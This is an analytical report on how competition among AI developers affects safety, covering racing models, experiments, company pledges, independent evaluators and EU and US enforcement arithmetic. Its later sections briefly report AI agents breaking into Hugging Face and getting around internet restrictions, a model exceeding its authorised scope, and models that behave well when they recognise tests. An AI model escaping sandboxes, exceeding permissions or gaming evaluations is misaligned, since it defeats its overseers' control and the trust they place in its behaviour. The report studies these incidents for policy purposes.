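In most of these models, firms make one choice and then wait for the outcome. In practice, they can speed up or slow down as they watch each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

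A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep to the speed of safety research, which is a fraction g of full speed, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they avoid the risk that comes with racing. When the hazard is constant, the two firms together do better at the slower speed if the hazard is greater than (1 − g)(α − β). For example, if racing makes profits grow by 10% a year and safety research moves at 60% of full speed, racing adds 4 percentage points to annual growth, so both firms would be better off keeping pace with safety research if the hazard is above 4% a year.

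That comparison treats the two firms as one, but each may still be tempted to race ahead of the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and their pacing strategy is not. At intermediate levels, either can happen, depending on what the firms expect of each other. When the hazard is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. The threat that both will race in future can also help keep them pacing now.

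A high risk of disaster leads to restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in the suicide region, probably because both firms in their model earn profits for as long as no disaster occurs. In a race where the winner takes nearly everything, the loser has little to protect and so little reason to be careful. The market for AI assistants currently looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, since several companies earn revenue from AI models that are not the best.

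Pacing is harder when firms can hide new capabilities. If a capability becomes visible only when a firm deploys it, the firm can build a lead before its rival can respond, and the longer the capability stays hidden, the larger the lead. Fudenberg and Koh study only two firms, so they don't show whether restraint would last among three or ten, where each firm would have more rivals to watch.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability. Teams choose only once, so seeing a rival's progress doesn't help them punish it for speeding up. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft, point to another of that model's assumptions, that the slightest lead wins. When luck also plays a part, as in their own model, two rivals who learn that they are far apart can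 relax, but two who learn that they are close compete harder. Openness usually makes the race safer unless small leads are decisive, in which case it does more harm than good.

Emery and colleagues also vary which firms can cause a disaster in their model. The race becomes riskier as more of the danger comes from the losing firm. Firms that are behind take fewer precautions, and each firm relies on the other's instead of taking its own. A standard that covered only the leading developers would miss the risk from firms that are behind.

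### Experiments with people and language models

People may not behave as the equations predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants on the online platform Prolific and had them race in pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. They could see each other's previous choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

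*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rules of the race. In each round, a player chooses Safe, which moves them forward by 1, or Unsafe, which moves them forward by 1.5. If both players choose Safe, each earns 1 that round, and if both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If their choices differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player earns 0.6. The race has a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onwards, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end wins 100, and tied players share it.

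The winner then risks losing everything. The probability of this loss is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that Domingos and Han set at 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser keeps the earnings from each round without this risk.

These rules make a small lead very valuable. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 each. If one player chooses Unsafe once and the other does not notice and catch up, the first finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. The first player's expected payoff is then about 99, even when the maximum risk is 90%.

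Domingos and Han had committed in advance to comparing the 60% and 90% groups, and found no clear difference in how often people chose Unsafe. In an exploratory analysis, they found that later Unsafe choices were linked to the opponent's previous move, whether the player was ahead or behind, and the player's own first move. The finding about falling behind is less secure than if the test had been planned in advance, but it fits the rules, since a player who is behind gets nothing from the prize without catching up.

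The experiment provides little evidence about shared catastrophes, because only the winner can lose everything. It also has only two players, so it can't show what happens when more join.

Pham and colleagues ran the game with seven language models and added races between three, four and five players. The models followed different strategies, and even two that chose Unsafe equally often could respond quite differently to an opponent's move or to falling behind. The rate of Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily as the number of players increased, and the pattern varied by model.

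Before interpreting these choices, Pham and colleagues checked whether the models understood the game. Some could recall the rules but failed to keep track of the race or calculate expected payoffs, and changing the required answer format could alter their later moves. The researchers therefore call the results exploratory.

Adding players also changed the payoff in each round. Under the game's formula, each player gains 1 per round when two players both choose Safe, but loses 0.2 when five players all choose it. A model that chose Unsafe more often in a larger group might have been responding to the lower payoff for Safe rather than to the number of rivals. A better test of market structure would keep the payoff for safe development constant and expose all players to the same disaster.

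### The assumptions that decide the answer

The models' results differ partly because they cover different dangers. Buyers notice everyday errors in customer-service chatbots, so competition may support a rule about them. The harms from catastrophic risks in training fall mostly on others, so there is more reason to worry about additional rivals. Even then, the effect of adding a fourth or fifth developer on the others' incentives is less certain than the effect of adding a second.

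| Assumption | Rivalry weakens safety when | Rivalry does less damage, or helps, when |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Each firm counts only its share of the danger, and that share shrinks as firms join (Gan's main version) | Each firm counts the same fraction of its own danger however many rivals it has, and a larger field makes winning less likely (Polborn, Gan's alternative version) |
| Whether customers can see safety | Disasters are rare or hard to trace, so safety wins no sales (*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*) | Accidents cost business customers money, and safer firms take sales from their rivals (Tsoy) |
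| Whether resources are fixed | Firms share a fixed pool and shift it towards speed as more of them join (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) | There are few firms, and each has enough for both speed and safety (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) |
| Whether rivals' progress is visible | Firms choose once, are close together, and a small lead decides the race (Armstrong and colleagues, Emery and colleagues) | Firms can respond to each other over time and the hazard is high (Fudenberg and Koh), or small leads are not decisive (Emery and colleagues) |

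## What companies and other industries have done under competition

AI companies have been making joint safety promises since 2023, long enough to compare some of them with what the companies later did. The record covers too few firms and years to establish how the number of rivals affects safety. Researchers have better data on older industries, such as vehicle inspection and banking, where they could compare many firms or follow the same ones for a decade.

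### Joint promises from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models and share information about risks. A year later, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) found more red-teaming, in which people probe a model for flaws, but no meaningful transparency or accountability. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who reviewed the companies' replies, said it was unclear whether they would have taken the same steps without the commitments.

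Nine more companies eventually signed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on their public disclosures. The average score was a little over half the available points. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 scored zero. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it would also score zero, so the study measures openness better than safety.

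Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 that set out what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Twelve of the 20 published a framework. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded these against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries and gave them scores between 8% and 35%.

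Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google DeepMind of breaking the safety commitments it made in Seoul, which Google denied. Slow paperwork or pressure to keep up with rivals could explain the delay.

Companies can follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with a law, the EU's AI Act. By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI, the maker of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer signed.

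Meta still has to meet the Act's requirements another way, and the Act gave the European Commission the power to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026. A company that signs the code therefore knows its rivals in Europe have the same basic duties whether or not they sign. Signatories to the White House and Seoul commitments had no such assurance.

### Promises that depend on rivals

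In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework saying that it might relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly, and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar provision in a footnote.

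The reasoning behind these clauses resembles Polborn's argument that one developer's caution achieves nothing if a rival is reckless. That may be true of a catastrophe that a single system could cause, but it is less true of fraud or cyberattacks, where each additional assistant without safeguards gives criminals another tool.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its original 2023 policy had committed it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate for the next level of capability. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which had no exception for a close race, but it fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a close race makes the leader less careful.

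The new policy relies more on published risk reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that covers AI speeding up AI research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of how people used the model had a small sample and was not very informative about the overall risk. Even a weak risk report can inform outsiders, because they can criticise it, but it doesn't stop a training run.

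These are the clearest cases in which rivalry explains a retreat, since the companies' own terms mention competitors. But a company may also name a competitor to justify a decision it wanted to make for other reasons.

### Companies that slowed down alone

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning training and work on its next model, Astra, and slowed its other development work. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the pause in training models for deployment lasted two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

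After discovering break-ins by its own models, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

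None of these decisions depended on a rival doing the same. Both companies paused after failures of their own, so pausing within weeks of each other is not evidence that one responded to the other's restraint.

The short pauses also did developers fairly little competitive harm. Under Gan's estimate of the value of a head start, a two-week delay reduces a developer's odds against a rival by less than 4%. ChatGPT's share of web visits rose slightly between July and September, so consumers did not noticeably punish OpenAI for either the incident or the pause. A developer that falls behind in training would lose customers, if at all, only when its next model came out.

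Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more, because OpenAI gave up sales of a model it had planned to release. But a model that goes beyond its instructions is also a poor product, especially for businesses that would give it access to their files and accounts. Competition for customers can encourage caution here, but it gives companies less reason to pause a model that works well and could also help someone make a weapon.

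California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. No court has tested that claim yet, and the pauses are some evidence against it, although they came after the harm.

### Letting evaluators inside

On 12 September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, without waiting for other companies. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Competition seemed to work in favour of safety here, by making it awkward for one company to offer less than another.

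Earlier outside checks were much smaller. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

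The companies took longer to agree on the terms than to make the promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open during the talks, and METR's staff had started work there by 15 October. A month later, OpenAI announced its own arrangements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

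| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Six staff with access close to that of internal risk teams, but not to customer data or model architecture; Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
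| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they can speak with |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
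| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

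Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the limits of its work, including what it was unable to see, as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable.

Anthropic's choice of evaluators has critics too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that companies with significant commercial ties to a developer should not evaluate it.

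Competition therefore helped produce OpenAI's pledge but did not determine how much access followed. Altman could make the same promise as Amodei within a day, and few customers will compare the contracts. A common standard would have to specify details such as access to internal messages and the right to publish. Otherwise, each company could decide for itself what the promise requires.

### The White House accord

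In the accord of 29 September, six companies jointly committed to outside review. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The leaders of Microsoft, AMD and other technology companies attended the meeting but did not sign. xAI was the only signatory that had not joined the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud companies, had joined those commitments but did not join the accord.

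Besides the internal teams, outside auditors and board committees, the one-page accord asks companies to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended access to computer systems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. One company's auditor could test whether agents escape from a sealed environment while another's only reviewed documents, and both companies could claim compliance.

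The accord followed other voluntary arrangements that summer. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Large developers met officials in August to clear up confusion over regulation. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. A small group can settle rules quickly in private, but other developers cannot easily follow standards they have not seen.

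The signatories are also due to announce by 31 December how they will implement their internal controls, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. It is too early to judge compliance with those controls. The accord is worded loosely enough that OpenAI has already counted its four outside assessments towards its commitments.

### Inspectors who compete for customers

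Letting companies choose their own auditors can give auditors a reason to be lenient, as it has in vehicle inspection. In New York State, private garages test cars for emissions, and drivers choose which garage to use. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. New garages also used leniency to attract business.

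Drivers wanted to pass their emissions tests, other people breathed the pollution, and state limits on test fees made it hard for testing stations to compete on price. The same could happen with AI assistants when users find a safeguard annoying and removing it harms someone else. Free assistants also can't cut their prices to win users, so loosening safeguards may be one of the few ways a new provider can attract them. The comparison fails when customers bear the harm themselves, as when a company's AI agent deletes the company's files.

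The study applies even more directly to AI auditors. If developers can choose their auditors, one with a reputation for strictness may lose work to a more accommodating one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) suggests a remedy. It describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat with about 470 industrial plants that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings.

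Auditors in that group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. AI developers could pay into a similar fund and let a public body assign the auditors. Rechecking the auditors' work would be harder, because there is no agreed unit for measuring dangerous behaviour in an AI model, as there is for pollution. There are also far fewer qualified AI evaluators than pollution auditors.

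### Self-regulation without sanctions

The US chemical industry adopted a programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The industry's trade association required its members to accept the programme's codes on pollution and safety, but at first it had no independent inspections and expelled no one for breaking the codes.

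King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical firms, using data on about 3,600 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's toxic emissions by how harmful the chemicals were and compared the result with that of similarly sized facilities in the same line of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has difficulty regulating itself without explicit sanctions, because poor performers can join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

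Later research found that the programme's effect depends on the type of harm. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that participation increased plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Their separate study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), found that participation reduced accidents by about 69%. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and appear on the news, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

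AI companies may likewise do better at preventing failures that embarrass or damage them than at reducing diffuse harms such as fraud. Like early Responsible Care, the White House accord has no penalties, although it requires outside review. Its six signatories can also watch one another more easily than the trade association's many members could. But an assistant's users cannot see how its developer trained it, while a chemical company's customers can inspect what they buy.

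### Self-regulation with a regulator behind it

Nuclear power is the usual example of successful self-regulation. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, US utilities with nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO teams, which include staff from other utilities, inspect each plant and give it a confidential rating, which INPO shares with the industry's chief executives. A poor rating embarrasses an executive in front of peers and can raise the plant's insurance costs.

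Joseph Rees studied the system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). His title refers to the utilities' belief that another accident at any one plant could close them all. Safety improved after INPO's founding. Automatic emergency shutdowns, for example, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. Rees had no comparison group, however, and government regulation also became stricter after 1979.

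Peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticised management at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the board of the company that ran the plant to act, and the company's top managers left. Rees concluded that INPO depended on the regulator's power to close a plant.

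AI developers also share some of the consequences of one another's failures. The Hugging Face break-in was OpenAI's failure, but the new laws people demanded afterwards would affect every developer. The industry has tried peer inspection once, on a small scale. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that each company relaxed some external safeguards so that the other could test its models properly. Anthropic found concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse.

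Peer inspection was easier for the nuclear utilities because most of them were regional monopolies in INPO's early years, so an engineer could show a visiting team everything without helping a competitor. A visitor from OpenAI could learn a great deal of commercially valuable information inside Anthropic. Independent evaluators are therefore more practical than peers for inspecting training, but there is still no regulator that could act on a bad report the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did at Peach Bottom.

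### Banks with something to lose

Economists have argued for decades about whether competition makes banks riskier. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) studied large US bank holding companies while states and the federal government were removing limits on competition. Banks with more market power held more capital and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors considered them safer. Keeley argued that as competition reduced banks' expected profits, they had less to lose by taking risks.

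Suppose a bank can make a loan that earns $30 million with 80% probability and otherwise bankrupts it. The expected gain is $24 million. If the bank's future profits are worth $200 million, the 20% chance of losing them is an expected loss of $40 million, so it declines. A bank with only $50 million of future profits has an expected loss of $10 million, which is less than the expected gain, so it accepts. Deposit insurance makes this risk-taking worse, because insured depositors have little reason to move their money to a more careful bank.

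In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, Boyd and De Nicoló (2005) showed that market power can have the opposite effect. Banks with few competitors charge more for loans. Borrowers who owe more have to take bigger risks to come out ahead, so more of them default, and the bank becomes less safe. In later work with Jalal on about 2,500 US banks and about 2,600 banks in 134 other countries, they found that failure was more likely in more concentrated markets.

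Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) combined the two effects of lower interest rates, which make loans safer but also reduce the income a bank can use to cover its losses. In their model, adding banks to a very concentrated market can make failure less likely, but adding them to a competitive market makes it more likely. The number of banks that minimizes the risk of failure lies somewhere in between and depends on the details of the loans.

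Keeley's argument applies to AI more easily than Boyd and De Nicoló's. A provider with a profitable assistant has more to lose from a disaster than one that is running out of money, so a struggling frontier developer may deserve more inspection than its market share suggests. But the argument holds only if the provider bears the loss, and no provider could pay for a catastrophe. Boyd and De Nicoló's mechanism has no close equivalent in AI because paying more for an assistant doesn't usually make a customer behave more recklessly, though high prices could push customers towards cheaper models with weaker safeguards.

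Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station inside large banks. Those supervisors have legal powers, and banks have to meet capital requirements whatever their competitors do. METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic, but it cannot order the company to change anything.

### A failure between two rivals

Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large passenger jets. Boeing was considering an entirely new aircraft when Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in December 2010. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Within weeks, Boeing decided to put new engines on its existing 737 instead of developing a new aircraft. It named the updated plane the 737 MAX.

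The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

In September 2020 a US House of Representatives committee blamed the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes on pressure to compete with Airbus, among other causes. Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training to fly the MAX, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if such training was required. That gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees,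 some of whom knew of problems and did not report them to the FAA.

Boeing and Airbus raced each other even though they were the only two manufacturers, and the lack of other rivals may have made the race more intense, because every large order that Boeing lost went to Airbus. This fits Polborn's finding that rivalry can be most dangerous between two players, although one case can't show that a third manufacturer would have made Boeing more careful. Airlines could not see the flaw in the software, and those that wanted to switch afterwards found that Airbus had already sold years of production. Users of AI assistants can't see such flaws either, but they can change provider in minutes.

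Aviation also had much stronger oversight than AI does. The FAA had to certify the MAX before it could carry passengers, and accident investigators published what they found. Even so, the agency let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash, although it had estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. Regulators grounded the MAX only after the second crash, and the United States kept it grounded for 20 months. Fewer than 400 were in service, so airlines could keep most of their flights going with other aircraft. A regulator could suspend a new AI model with similarly limited disruption if its predecessor remained available, but not if businesses had already rebuilt their work around the new one.

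## How the number of providers changes inspection and punishment

To enforce a safety standard, a regulator has to decide which companies the standard covers, inspect them, prove breaches and impose sanctions. Inspection is easier when there are few companies, because each gets more of the inspectors' time. But punishment can be harder, because a very large company can absorb a fine that would ruin a small one, and millions of people may depend on its product.

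### Deciding which companies the law covers

Most laws on frontier AI identify the developers they cover by how much computation they used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. These rules apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model.

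Epoch AI identified 33 models above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in a list that runs to about mid-2025. They came from 12 developers, including Aramco, Huawei and Nvidia as well as the makers of the best-known assistants. Another 22 models might have qualified. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028. A regulator that could evaluate ten a year would need 10 to 31 years to test each model once, although developers will have retired many older ones by then.

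California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Its strictest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to the National Law Review. The think tank Brookings estimates that five to eight companies meet this description, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

Brookings also claims that no current model reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, in which case the law would cover only companies that had started training one that does. But Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and, more speculatively, that Claude Opus 4 used 1.5 × 10²⁶. Outsiders can disagree because developers often don't publish how much computing power they used. A regulator may therefore have to ask a company whether the law applies to it.

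New York has not yet been able to enforce its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but its sponsors dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a State Assembly committee analysis.

Thresholds based on training do not cover a company that builds an assistant on someone else's model. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the EU's AI Office supervises assistants whose provider also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and assistants built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise the rest. If the market split into hundreds of small assistants running on a few models, the AI Office would still have only a few model developers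 to supervise, but authorities in 27 countries would share responsibility for the assistants.

### Inspecting them

Suppose a regulator can carry out ten thorough audits a year. With five firms, it can audit each one twice. With fifty, each firm has a one-in-five chance of an audit.

Suppose also that an audit has a 60% chance of finding and proving a breach if there is one. With two independent audits, a firm that breaks the rules faces an 84% chance of detection (1 − 0.4²). In the larger market the chance is 12% (0.2 × 0.6), and the regulator would need 100 audits a year to match the coverage it had with five firms. The 84% is probably too high for AI, because repeating a test adds little if the model recognises it and behaves well during it.

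The regulator could audit the five most dangerous of the fifty firms every year and pick five of the other 45 at random. The detection rate would then be 60% for the first group and about 7% for the second. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI favours this kind of priority. She thinks regulators should concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

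EU inspectors can get much deeper access than OpenAI and Anthropic have given outside evaluators. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a developer may have to give inspectors access to its source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure, up to the level its own employees have. The European Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the inspectors did, so the company cannot learn which tests to prepare for next time.

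Finding independent experts to inspect models is harder when there are few developers. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it has to consider whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. METR, SecureBio, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire have all recently made arrangements with OpenAI or Anthropic. Such ties don't automatically disqualify an expert, but a strict reading of the rule would exclude many of the people who know these models best.

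Tips from employees and customers cost much less than audits, and one tip line can serve fifty firms almost as easily as five. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. Tip lines may work less well for very small firms, because if only two or three people know about a breach, the employer could easily guess who reported it.

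### Proving a breach

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a model developer only if it finds that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Negligence is easier to show when there are many firms to compare. If 45 of 50 developers test whether a model can escape from a sealed environment before they release it, the other five will have trouble defending not doing so. If there are only three developers and each tests something different, there is no common practice to judge them against. A large company can also pay for years of litigation over a single finding, which is one reason for a regulator to write specific tests into the standard instead of requiring "appropriate"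 measures.

The AI Act may not cover the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts some research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether it covers them. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* say the Commission could treat the break-ins as failures to assess risk during internal research.

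### When a fine is large enough

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

P × F > G

Here P is the chance that the regulator detects and proves the breach, F is the fine, and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule. The EU's maximum fine for model developers is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

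A company with a turnover of €40 billion therefore risks a fine of at most €1.2 billion. If releasing a model without the required tests would earn it an extra €2 billion, the breach is profitable even when detection is certain. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine is 15% of turnover. The table gives the chance of detection needed to deter two breaches of different value. The gains are assumptions, set in proportion to each company's size.

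| Turnover | Maximum fine | Fine as share of turnover | Detection needed if the gain is 1% of turnover | Detection needed if the gain is 5% of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | 15% | 7% | 33% |
| €500 million | €15 million | 3% | 33% | No fine is enough |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | 3% | 33% | No fine is enough |

The deterrent effect of these fines also depends on the chance of detection, which in the audit example is 84% with five companies and 12% with fifty. If the five companies each have a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine deters breaches worth up to about €1 billion, or 2.5% of turnover. If the fifty companies each have a turnover of €100 million, it deters breaches worth up to €1.8 million, or 1.8% of turnover, because the €15 million minimum ceiling offsets much of the drop in detection. If the fifty companies had a turnover of €500 million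 each, the same €1.8 million would be less than 0.4% of turnover.

A small company may not have €15 million, though. A start-up with €2 million in assets can't lose more than that, and at a 12% chance of detection its expected loss is only €240,000. Fines will also often be below the maximum, because the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether the fine is proportionate, and what the company has promised under a code of practice.

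The gain from a breach also depends on the number of rivals. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to run a month of extra tests, skipping them was worth $10 million without a close rival and $50 million with one. At an 84% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed about $12 million in the first case and $60 million in the second to deter a breach.

American penalties are much lower. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. To deter a breach worth $2 billion, a court would have to find at least 2,000 violations. New York's RAISE Act allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Laws like these affect the largest developers mainly through publicity and the threat of lawsuits.

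#### Keeping a model off the market

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can have a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is a stronger sanction than a fine. If the €40 billion company earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, a three-month suspension would cost it €2 billion in revenue, compared with a maximum fine of €1.2 billion. The company would save some running costs, but it would also lose the sales that made the breach worthwhile.

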